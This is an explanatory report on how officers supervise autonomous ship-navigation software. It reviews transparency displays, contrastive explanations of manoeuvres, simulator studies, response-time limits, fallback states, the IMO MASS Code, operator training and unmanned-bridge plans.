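Manawanui's autopilot held a heading, Royal Majesty's followed a programmed track, and the Lake Erie craft stayed near a point. None of these systems was choosing a route around other vessels. Three days before the Lake Erie collision, a craft in Baltimore struck a rowing scull after its testers had disabled its anti-collision system. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the rower jumped into the river just before the impact.

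The two groundings are therefore good evidence that crews can mistake a ship's mode or trust a position the system has lost. They provide no direct evidence about officers who disagree with a planner about the risk from another ship, or who cancel a correct manoeuvre because it surprised them.

An autonomous navigation planner could make a problem like Manawanui's harder to diagnose. When that ship held its course, the crew had two possible explanations, a failed thruster or an engaged autopilot. With a planner in control, the software might also have rejected the turn because of a vessel to starboard, and switching to hand steering could then be the wrong response. Besides thruster angles, an investigator would need to know which manoeuvres the planner had evaluated, why it rejected them and what the operator's screen displayed at the time.

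## Does showing the system's reasoning close the gap?

Designers try to show the software's reasoning on the operator's screen while there is still time to act, an approach known as transparency. An officer who wants to know why the ship isn't turning may have only a minute or two to find out.

### What a display can reveal

Showing everything the software knows on the radar screen would probably overload the operator. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) divides the information into three layers that a designer can add one at a time. The first layer shows the decision, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and the other layers work backwards from there.

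- Decision: the screen draws own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, marks it "GW" for give way, and lists the current and next actions. In their example, the operator can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.
- Analysis: the ship on a collision course turns red, and another that affects the manoeuvre turns orange. Labels give the type of encounter, and a marker around own ship shows where it has room to turn.
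- Input: every detected ship gets a green circle and a classification, and a table gives the state of the sensors.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on the whole project, reports that the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what a supervisor needs, and developed the screens in workshops with five.

A display can also show manoeuvres that the planner rejected. Each kind of information suits a different gap, and each leaves something open.

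| The display shows | Gap it could close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detected ships | The officer and the system have detected different things | A missed boat has no symbol, so the officer has to notice that one is absent |
| The risk from each ship | They judge the same ship differently | Which of them is right |
| The planned manoeuvre | The officer doesn't know what the ship will do next | Why it will do it |
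| The reason for the manoeuvre | The officer takes a correct turn for a mistake | Whether the data behind the reason are correct |
| Rejected manoeuvres | The officer can't see why the ship isn't doing what they would do | Manoeuvres that the planner never considered |

Transparency helps least when the software has missed something. An officer on the bridge who has seen a fishing boat can check whether it has a green circle on the screen. An operator ashore, who sees the boat only if a camera picks it up, may have nothing to compare with the screen.

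The operator also needs to know which mode is active and who has control, and to notice when either changes. A message on the screen may not be enough. Most of the robot operators in Dehais and colleagues' study overlooked such a message, as did the officers of the Royal Majesty.

### Thirty-four navigators

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested transparency in an experiment published in 2024 as *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a collision-avoidance system. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency. In the complex situations, something such as a buoy or another ship blocked some of own ship's possible manoeuvres.

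| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | Worsened |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worsened |
| Time to understand the system's decision and plan | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

Transparency cancelled out the effect of traffic complexity on comprehension, which is level 2 of situation awareness. Navigators with more information understood the system's reasoning well even in difficult traffic, where an awareness gap would probably do the most harm.

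The results for workload and time may be connected, because people who can take longer over a screen don't have to work harder to understand it. If another ship were three minutes away, an officer might find the same amount of reading a heavy load, or skip it. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses.

The experiment is good evidence that navigators can learn the software's planned actions from such a display. That directly addresses one kind of gap, in which the officer doesn't know what the ship will do next. But the navigators only interpreted the system's information and didn't take control of a ship, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have stopped a bad manoeuvre.

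### Seventeen earlier studies

The group's earlier review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a similar but less consistent pattern in 17 experiments, more than half of them military and none about shipping. Situation awareness improved or stayed the same in the nine studies that measured it. Only two studies found higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read.

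The location of the information seems to matter. The review describes three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators. When the display showed the automation's activity beside the component concerned, operators responded faster to faults and noticed more deviations. When separate screens showed the activity of automation that ran the whole plant, awareness did not improve and operators noticed fewer deviations. The kind of automation also changed, so the separate screens may not explain the worse results. Still, a designer could reasonably show the reason for a turn beside the ship that caused it instead of on another monitor.

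More detail did not always help. In one study, a robot told its operator what it had detected and how it was responding. Adding the purpose of the response, "in order to avoid a collision", did not improve the operator's awareness, perhaps because the operator could already guess it.

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people with no experience of the job, and the smallest had ten participants. The review's results therefore justify testing transparency on ships, but they don't reliably show how large the benefit will be.

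### Mixed results from a ship simulator

A later maritime study was less encouraging. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations and tested them on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, measuring awareness with SAGAT, the frozen-simulator test. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, but the layers did not improve awareness at every level. The researchers also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

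These results may be consistent with those from the 34 navigators. SAGAT relies on memory, and an officer may not bother to remember what the screen will show again in a moment. A display that projects the traffic 15 minutes ahead could also give the officer less reason to predict its movements. That would explain why people liked the level 3 layers, but it would also mean they depended on the software for the kind of thinking they need when it fails.

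Passive decisions are harder to interpret. Leaving the software alone is the right choice if its plan is safe, but dangerous if people do it because a clear, detailed display makes any plan look well considered.

The two studies are also less independent than they seem, because van de Merwe worked on both. Madsen and Brandsæter later helped test explanations based on rejected manoeuvres.

### Explaining a turn by comparing it with another

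People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. An officer who expected the ship to hold its course only needs to know why it turned instead, not a full account of the planner's calculations. Jose and colleagues call this kind of answer a contrastive explanation.

Their software compares the planner's choice, the manoeuvre with the lowest total penalty, with two alternatives. One is to carry on as planned, and the other is the lowest-penalty manoeuvre of a type that a navigator might have in mind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. For each alternative, it then finds the individual penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre has the largest advantage.

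Suppose that a ship is crossing from starboard. The costs below are invented.

| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Hold course | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| Breaking a rule | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Leaving the planned course | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Changing the previous command | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 55 | 49 |

The explanation for a turn to starboard depends on what the officer would have done instead. Compared with holding course, the turn scores 38 points lower on collision risk and 15 lower on breaking a rule, so the software gives collision risk as the reason. An officer wouldn't know what 38 points means, so the software converts it into passing distance. The screen might show that the turn would take the ship past at 0.8 miles instead of 0.2. Compared with turning to port, the largest reduction is 30 points on breaking a rule, so the screen would show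 the number of the rule.

The software simulates the traffic in five-second steps until the planner first changes course or speed, then explains that decision before the ship acts on it.

Giving a single reason keeps the message short, but the officer would not learn that holding course also breaks a rule. The method also considers only criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre did better, so the explanation never includes the case against it. If holding course had scored 14 instead of 55, the screen would still show a reason for turning, but the officer could not tell from it how close the choice was. If the system had missed a fishing boat to starboard, the boat would be absent from all three columns and the explanation would look just as convincing.

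### Four officers, four encounters

Jose and colleagues showed videos of four encounters to four experienced officers, all of whom held or had held management-level certificates. Own ship was a fast eight-metre boat in calm water with no land to avoid, and the software had the exact positions of the other vessels. The officers could pause and rewind each video before deciding whether to accept the manoeuvre or take control.

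| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One vessel, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One vessel, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two crossing vessels, one with priority over own ship and one without | 3 | 1 |

The three officers who declined the manoeuvre for the two head-on vessels wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. An explanation can't remove this difference, because the officers could understand why the planner had chosen its manoeuvre and still think that a short radio call, which the planner had no way to make, would produce a better one.

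The result is also mildly encouraging, because the explanations evidently did not make the officers accept everything. But one officer said that having an alternative to compare made the manoeuvre in this same encounter easier to accept. The study can't show who decided better, because the researchers did not set out to score the decisions.

In a questionnaire, the officers rated the explanations as useful but were less sure that they contained enough information for a decision. The officers lacked some of what they would normally use, such as a full electronic chart or a live camera picture. From their answers about reacting quickly, the researchers concluded that explanations add to workload, but they did not measure workload directly. Explanations seem most likely to add to workload in simple encounters. One officer said of the first encounter, "I didn't pay much attention to the explanations",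 because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

Four officers are enough to reveal a problem that designers had overlooked, such as the wish to call the other ships, but too few to show how common it is. Even if the officers had been a random sample, three out of four would be compatible with anything from about 19% to 99% of all officers. Every officer saw explanations in every encounter, so the study can't show whether they would have decided differently without them. Jose and colleagues add that the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty.

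### Hiding the less important information

Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the officer asks for them, which would make sense if explanations are useful in hard encounters and a nuisance in easy ones. Three of the four officers in their study wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre themselves. However, an experiment on engine-room displays shows how this approach could go wrong.

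*Advancing maritime technology* (2024) reports on 16 marine engineers who each monitored four simulated engine-room scenarios over a video link. One display showed only the most important readings and hid the rest behind a click, while the other showed everything. Each scenario lasted nine and a half minutes and contained two faults, such as a worn cooling-water pump.

In the two easier scenarios, the displays made no significant difference to awareness, response times or the number of faults detected. In the two harder ones, the full display was better.

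| Harder scenarios | Better display | p |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the engine's condition | Full | 0.013 |
| Self-rated demand on attention | Full (lower) | 0.014 |
| Speed in noticing the pump fault | Full | 0.042 |
| Speed in noticing a blocked turbocharger filter | Full | 0.003 |

Engineers also detected both of these faults more often with the full display. Their mistakes suggest that change blindness, or failing to notice a change, may explain the difference. For example, in one scenario the cooling-water pressure fell from 2.1 to 1.5 bar, and an engineer who still answered 2.1 had remembered the old reading but missed the drop. The paper reports more change blindness with the pared-down display in the harder scenarios (p = 0.015), but the published test statistic doesn't match that p-value, so this result is less certain than the others.

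The researchers had expected the engineers to open the hidden readings occasionally, when the main ones were unclear. Instead, most of them clicked continually, so the simpler screen added to their work, and the clicking kept their attention near the mouse pointer.

Officers are most likely to want an explanation in a difficult encounter, and those were the conditions in which the extra step needed to see hidden engine readings did harm. Explanations on demand could do less harm, because an officer might need only one click to ask why the ship is turning. The software could also remove that step by opening the explanation itself when several ships are close.

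### Displays that respond to the operator

Zhang and colleagues propose going further and changing the display according to the operator's condition as well as the traffic. Their framework would combine three kinds of information:

- the ship's mode, the confidence of its sensors, the applicable COLREGs and the predicted passing distances
- traffic density, visibility, weather and the quality of the radio link
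- how quickly the operator responds, signs of workload, past interventions, and measures of trust and awareness

The software would use these to decide whether to show an overview, a reason, the uncertainty, alternatives or instructions for an emergency takeover. An operator with little to do might get the full reasoning, and one dealing with two ships at once might see only the deadline and the safest turn.

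This is a proposal, and its hardest part is estimating the operator's condition. Dybvik and colleagues' Tetris experiment suggested that low brain activity can mean either boredom or overload. The software could therefore give more text to someone who was already overwhelmed, or hide the reason for a turn from an officer who had time to read it.

An adaptive display could also create a new awareness gap. If a sensor warning disappears, the operator has to know whether the sensor has recovered or the software has hidden the warning because the operator seems too busy. The display would avoid the most serious cases if it always showed the planned track, the active mode and any sensor fault, and adapted only the explanations.

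### Mariners' own expectations

Mariners seem open to this kind of help but worried about its effect on their judgement. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants assessed still pictures of two traffic situations, one clear and one crowded. They then saw the pictures again with advice from a "maritime assistant", which showed how much speed and rudder had each contributed to its decision.

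Average trust was almost the same in both situations (p = 0.94). Participants tended to disagree with negative statements about the assistant, such as that it was deceptive, but were neutral about positive ones. Trust did not differ significantly by age or sea experience. Few participants said they had changed their decision after seeing the advice.

That last result is weak evidence of healthy independence, because the assistant's advice was always correct and most participants had already reached the expected answer by themselves. They had no reason to change it, and the survey can't show what they would have done with bad advice.

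Their written comments were more pointed. Some welcomed a tool that could give young officers confidence or free up time to look more closely at the traffic. Others feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, or that a faulty sensor would lead to bad advice. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and they may have been more interested in the technology than most.

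### Better judgement or readier agreement?

The fear that officers will stop thinking can be tested, but not with an overall score for correct decisions alone. In an invented example, an officer reviews 100 plans, ten of which are unsafe. Explanations could raise the number of correct decisions from 78 to 89 in two very different ways.

| | No explanation | Explanation improves judgement | Explanation encourages agreement |
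|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plans accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 81 | 88 |
| Unsafe plans rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 89 | 89 |

An officer who simply agrees with the system more often will score better in any study where most of its plans are safe. Researchers therefore have to report decisions about safe and unsafe plans separately, and include enough unsafe plans for those results to be meaningful.

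In the closest maritime test, *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students did a much simplified task, steering a simulated ship on their own computers. In 32 of the 40 encounters, they had to turn left or right, and software recommended a direction. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Beforehand, the researchers explained that the advice took account of passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. The students followed the advice more often than those in an earlier experiment, and passed the other ship more safely.

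This isn't clear evidence of better judgement, because someone who followed every recommendation without thinking would have turned the right way 28 times out of 32. The earlier software had also ignored the collision rules, so the advice had changed along with the explanation. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed the software's confidence next to each recommendation, but this brought no benefit.

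Studies of uncrewed military vehicles distinguish between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each made 200 decisions about whether to accept automated advice on which vehicle to send on a mission. The advice was right 75% of the time. When the screen showed more of the system's reasoning, the students decided more accurately and faster, and reported less workload. But in two earlier experiments that the paper describes, most of the gain came from accepting good advice, not from rejecting bad advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

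Labels showing the software's confidence had a similar weakness. When the software was less confident, the students in the 2024 experiment rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the same kind of information with and without a recommendation. People seemed to examine the information more closely without a recommendation, but it improved their decisions only when they had one. It was apparently more useful for assessing a plan than for making one. This is promising for an officer who has to approve a manoeuvre, but less so for one who has rejected the software's manoeuvre and has to find a better one.

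The software's usual reliability also seems to affect how carefully people read its reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues describe another experiment by Gegoff's group, in which participants knew in advance how reliable the advice would be. More transparency helped them reject bad advice when the software was less reliable. But they still tended to accept bad advice from highly reliable software, perhaps because they no longer checked the reasons closely. Ship operators will mostly supervise highly reliable software, since a planner that often made mistakes would be unlikely to stay in service.

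## Can operating limits, staffing and rules keep the gap manageable?

A clear display helps only an operator who is looking at it. Companies and regulators can also keep most gaps from becoming urgent by limiting where the software acts alone, deciding who has to be within reach, and setting rules for passing control between software and people.

### The operational envelope

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) proposes that each autonomous ship have a defined "operational envelope". The envelope describes the conditions in which the ship may operate, such as traffic density, wind and the state of its sensors, and assigns each task in those conditions to software, a person or both. The car industry's similar description for self-driving cars leaves out the human's responsibilities.

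One example is a short voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. Software navigates in normal traffic, while the operator is responsible for berthing and for navigating in port or in dense traffic. An operator who knows this in advance is less likely to assume that the software is avoiding other ships when it isn't.

The envelope also depends on two times:

- T_MR, the maximum response time, is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.
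- T_DL, the response deadline, is the shortest time for which the software can keep the ship safe without help.

The operator can safely be away from the controls only while:

T_DL > T_MR

The software must also be able to calculate the deadline and alert the operator at least that long before it needs help. If it can't, the operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away.

Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough T_MR values of 20 minutes for crew who are asleep and one minute for crew who are awake but doing something else. Suppose two ships are approaching head-on at 15 knots each, and the software on one of them detects that it can't resolve the encounter when they are ten miles apart. The distance shrinks by half a mile a minute, so the ships will meet in 20 minutes. If that ship has to start turning four minutes before then, T_DL is 16 minutes.

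| Officer | T_MR | T_DL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, doing other work | 1 min | 16 min | Condition holds, with 15 minutes to spare |
| Asleep | 20 min | 16 min | Condition fails by 4 minutes |

The officer could sleep only if the software recognised the problem more than 12 miles away. Otherwise, the officer would have to be awake before the ship entered waters where such encounters are likely.

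The condition compares the slowest response with the earliest deadline, so averages are not enough to test it. Some of the masters surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed far longer than the average.

Better displays and stricter limits make the condition easier to meet. A display that helps the officer understand the traffic sooner reduces T_MR. Keeping the software out of crowded water, or slowing the ship, usually increases T_DL. But an operator with several ships may be busy with another one when the alarm sounds, which increases T_MR.

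Each function has its own deadline, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If the software can navigate for another 40 minutes but a cooling fault will stop the engine in 12, the officer has 12 minutes.

Some operating limits are easy to predict. A ship doing 15 knots that is ten nautical miles from the edge of its permitted area will reach it in 40 minutes, which could give even a sleeping officer time to wake up and prepare. Traffic is harder to predict because, as Rødseth and colleagues point out, software generally can't know what the person steering another ship will do in a complex situation.

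The condition doesn't help if the software hasn't detected the problem. If it misses a fishing boat, it will calculate a deadline as if the boat weren't there, and the officer will get no warning. A drifting gyrocompass could cause the same failure. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues write in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that AI performs well only in situations its training or programming covers. This makes its true performance hard to quantify, so a deadline that depends on an AI detector is partly a guess about what the detector will miss.

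### Stopping and other fallbacks

An operator may still respond late, so the ship must be able to stay safe in the meantime. In the design by Rødseth and colleagues, the software signals the operator to intervene when traffic becomes too dense, and keeps steering while it waits. If the operator doesn't respond by a deadline, the software switches to a fallback, such as stopping and holding position until the operator takes control.

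This protects the ship even if the operator has no idea what is happening. It also turns some dangerous encounters into delays. A small ferry that can hold its position in a quiet harbour might wait ten minutes without much risk.

Stopping can also be dangerous. In the canal experiment, stopping for one boat put the ferry in the path of another. A ship that stops in the head-on encounter above would still be in front of an oncoming ship doing 15 knots. If stopping takes longer than turning, the software has to start the fallback sooner, so the operator has less time to respond.

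Rødseth and colleagues use the term "minimum risk condition" for a fallback because a fully safe condition may not exist. A ship with a stopped engine, for example, can still drift, so the crew has limited time to act. If the ship drifts at one knot towards a shoal a mile away, the crew has an hour. At two knots and half a mile, it has 15 minutes, which is too little for an officer who needs 20 minutes.

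The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, calls for predefined fallback states that the crew can test. If the risk assessment shows a need, the ship should have more than one independent fallback. It should also be possible to drop anchor remotely or automatically during a fallback, which would help in shallow water but not in mid-ocean.

The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. Without that message, an officer arriving on the bridge could mistake a deliberate stop for an engine failure, much as the officers on HMNZS Manawanui mistook an engaged autopilot for a thruster failure.

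### What the MASS Code asks for

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and uses "should" rather than "must". Its provisions address several kinds of awareness gap but often set no measurable standard.

| Subject | Provision in the code | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Operators can interpret the system's output, check its decisions and override it | How much explanation they need |
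| Handover | Operators get "ample time and sufficient information" to establish awareness and take responsibility | How many minutes are ample |
| Alerts | If practicable, each situation triggers only one alert, which explains the consequences and helps the operator choose a response | How many false alarms are acceptable |
| Control | Only one place has control at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore show which | Whether a busy operator will notice a change |
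| Staffing | Each ship has its own manning document, and a centre with several ships has an overall plan | How many ships one operator may supervise |

The rules on control address a known danger, confusion during a transfer of control. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience in Uncrewed Autonomous* cites the warship USS John S McCain, whose crew mishandled the controls during a transfer and believed they had lost steering. The ship veered off course in the Singapore Strait and collided with a tanker, killing some of the warship's crew. The MASS Code also calls for an override that is simple, works independently of the navigation system and gives control immediately, but operators would still have to realise that they need it.

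Under the code, a human master remains responsible in every mode of operation, and a ship has only one master at a time. The master can work ashore if no one is on board, but otherwise should be on the ship. These rules would settle some of the uncertainty over authority that Man and Persson found on ferries, but the code applies only to cargo ships.

IMO also included alerts for a system that is about to exceed its limits and for a ship that can't enter a fallback state. The first could give an operator time to prepare, but when the second sounds, the operator may be the last defence. At a centre with several ships, an operator should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass some to a colleague. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reviewing the assumptions behind that approval.

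Under the code, companies should consider emotional pressure and stress on the people involved, and the documents for approving a ship should let the authorities evaluate the operators' expected workload. Watchkeeping duties should also keep operators attentive, but the code doesn't specify how to achieve this, and the experiments on monitoring don't provide a simple method.

One especially demanding provision is that crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions safely. A company can meet part of this by having a qualified person at the console, but that person may have lost track of the traffic. The company would therefore also need exercises or tests to show that its operators are prepared.

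Under the rules on records, the ship should keep electronic data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations and automated decisions. After an accident, these data could help investigators find out why a planner rejected a turn.

The code would not have covered most of the accidents that investigators have explained so far. It does not cover naval ships such as Manawanui or passenger ships such as Royal Majesty. Better automation alone does not make a ship a MASS, so the code also does not cover confusion over an ordinary autopilot. Governments can choose to apply it to vessels under 500 gross tonnage, which include most small survey craft.

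### The way to binding rules

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the timetable for a mandatory code. In December 2026, a working group is due to start planning a trial period in which governments gather experience with the voluntary code. IMO intends to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

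This schedule may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), several delegations thought it unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

The committee also postponed some of the questions that matter most for awareness gaps, including Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction to the code, which it decided to consider during the trial period. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience to decide whether a remote operations centre could count as part of a ship's bridge. The final text allows governments to treat it as part of the bridge, so that existing watchkeeping rules can apply to remote operators.

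A delay in setting a time limit for handovers isn't necessarily bad, because a limit set by IMO in 2026, say ten minutes, would have been based on little more than simulator studies and masters' recollections. Until there is a number, however, two governments can approve very different arrangements as giving "ample time".

### Training remote operators

Under the voluntary code, remote operators need at least the qualifications that STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, requires. They should also train in remote operation and get to know their particular ship and remote centre. If a ship has both a crew and a remote centre, they should practise emergencies together. IMO plans to write detailed guidance during the trial period and binding training standards later.

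In 2021, the classification society DNV published what Marine Link's *DNV Publishes Standards for Remote Control Vessel Operators* (2021) describes as the industry's first competence standard for remote vessel operators. DNV's *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021) covers the tasks of monitoring and controlling vessels from shore and sets out a basic list of skills. In a companion document, DNV describes how to certify and recertify operators and says that schemes should address work that needs extra skills.

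The management-level table in the UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* includes knowledge of vessel and centre certification, data networks, cyber security, and health and safety rules. An examination is one way to demonstrate this knowledge. A table on the website of the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) is more practical. It requires a watch officer in a remote centre to be able to explain how a MASS differs from a conventional ship and apply the procedures for different remote-control modes.

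Such training should reduce confusion about modes and help operators understand what the software can't do, but they can't learn from it which boats the software has missed on a particular watch. Operators may also forget what they learned or fail to use it, as on Manawanui, where the crew knew how to switch to hand steering but didn't. Operators therefore need practice in noticing a problem during a quiet watch, as well as an exam on how the system works.

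### Aided watchkeeping or an unmanned bridge?

Companies disagree about how much of the watch to give to software. Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own fleet, wants AI to help skilled officers. He told The Maritime Executive in September 2026 (*AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*) that a company whose crews are "happy with just being on board" won't benefit from the technology.

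Pedersen previously worked at Seaspan, where he expanded Orca AI's watchkeeping system from small trials to 100 ships. His team used the system's data to review how captains handled arrivals and departures, and gave them feedback. The article reports immediate safety improvements but gives no figures. The company also used the data to discuss risky patterns with local pilots, whose decisions had sometimes contributed to them.

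A strong argument for this approach is that an officer who still plans the manoeuvres has to keep predicting the traffic, and so keeps using the skill that faded most in the Isefjord experiment. The camera serves as a second lookout, which the officer can check by looking out of the window. Pedersen also doubts that companies will want to risk a ship breaking down in the Pacific with nobody on board.

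Polaris Shipping is considering a bolder arrangement in which the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier would be left unmanned in light traffic on the open ocean, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. It began studying the plan in June 2026 with the navigation company Avikus, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the classification society ABS. Polaris will use the ship's operating data and crew response times to decide when someone has to return to the bridge. ABS will assess the plan's safety and compliance with the rules.

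Leaving the bridge unmanned in open water could be safer than it sounds. An officer who watches an empty sea for four hours may stop paying attention. If the company accepts that people are poor at this task, the officer can rest and be less tired when a difficult encounter occurs. Open water also gives the ship more room and usually more time, so the condition T_DL > T_MR is easier to meet there than near a port. Avikus expects unmanned bridges to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

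The two arrangements leave different gaps.

| Gap | Officer on watch with an AI lookout | Unmanned bridge in open ocean |
|---|---|---|
| The officer and the software detect different things | Smaller if each checks the other | Nobody on the bridge can see a boat that the software has missed |
| They judge the same ship differently | Remains, but the officer decides | May not emerge until the officer takes over |
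| The officer doesn't know the next manoeuvre | Mostly disappears, because the officer plans it | Complete while the officer is away, and has to close during the handover |
| The officer is wrong about the mode or who has control | Remains for the ordinary autopilot | Can occur whenever the bridge changes between manned and unmanned |

An officer on watch can wrongly believe they know the traffic, whereas an absent officer knows they don't. But the officer on watch has some chance of noticing a mistake before the software alerts them, and an absent officer has almost none. Leaving the bridge unmanned is therefore reasonable only if the software rarely misses anything dangerous, which the Polaris study has not yet shown.

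Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, takes a middle position in *MASS Momentum*, arguing that more autonomy isn't always better and that companies should start with decision support and add functions as they gain experience. Kei also warns that training hasn't kept up with the technology and that the industry has no common benchmark for autonomous navigation. Without one, a company can't easily tell when it has enough evidence to leave the bridge empty.

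Unmanned bridges could make it harder to keep skilled officers. Officers who spend most of an ocean passage away from the controls get less practice, yet the software will call them for the encounters that are hardest for it to handle. A company that removes watches to save labour would still need officers as able and motivated as Pedersen wants, and would have to find other ways to keep them in practice.
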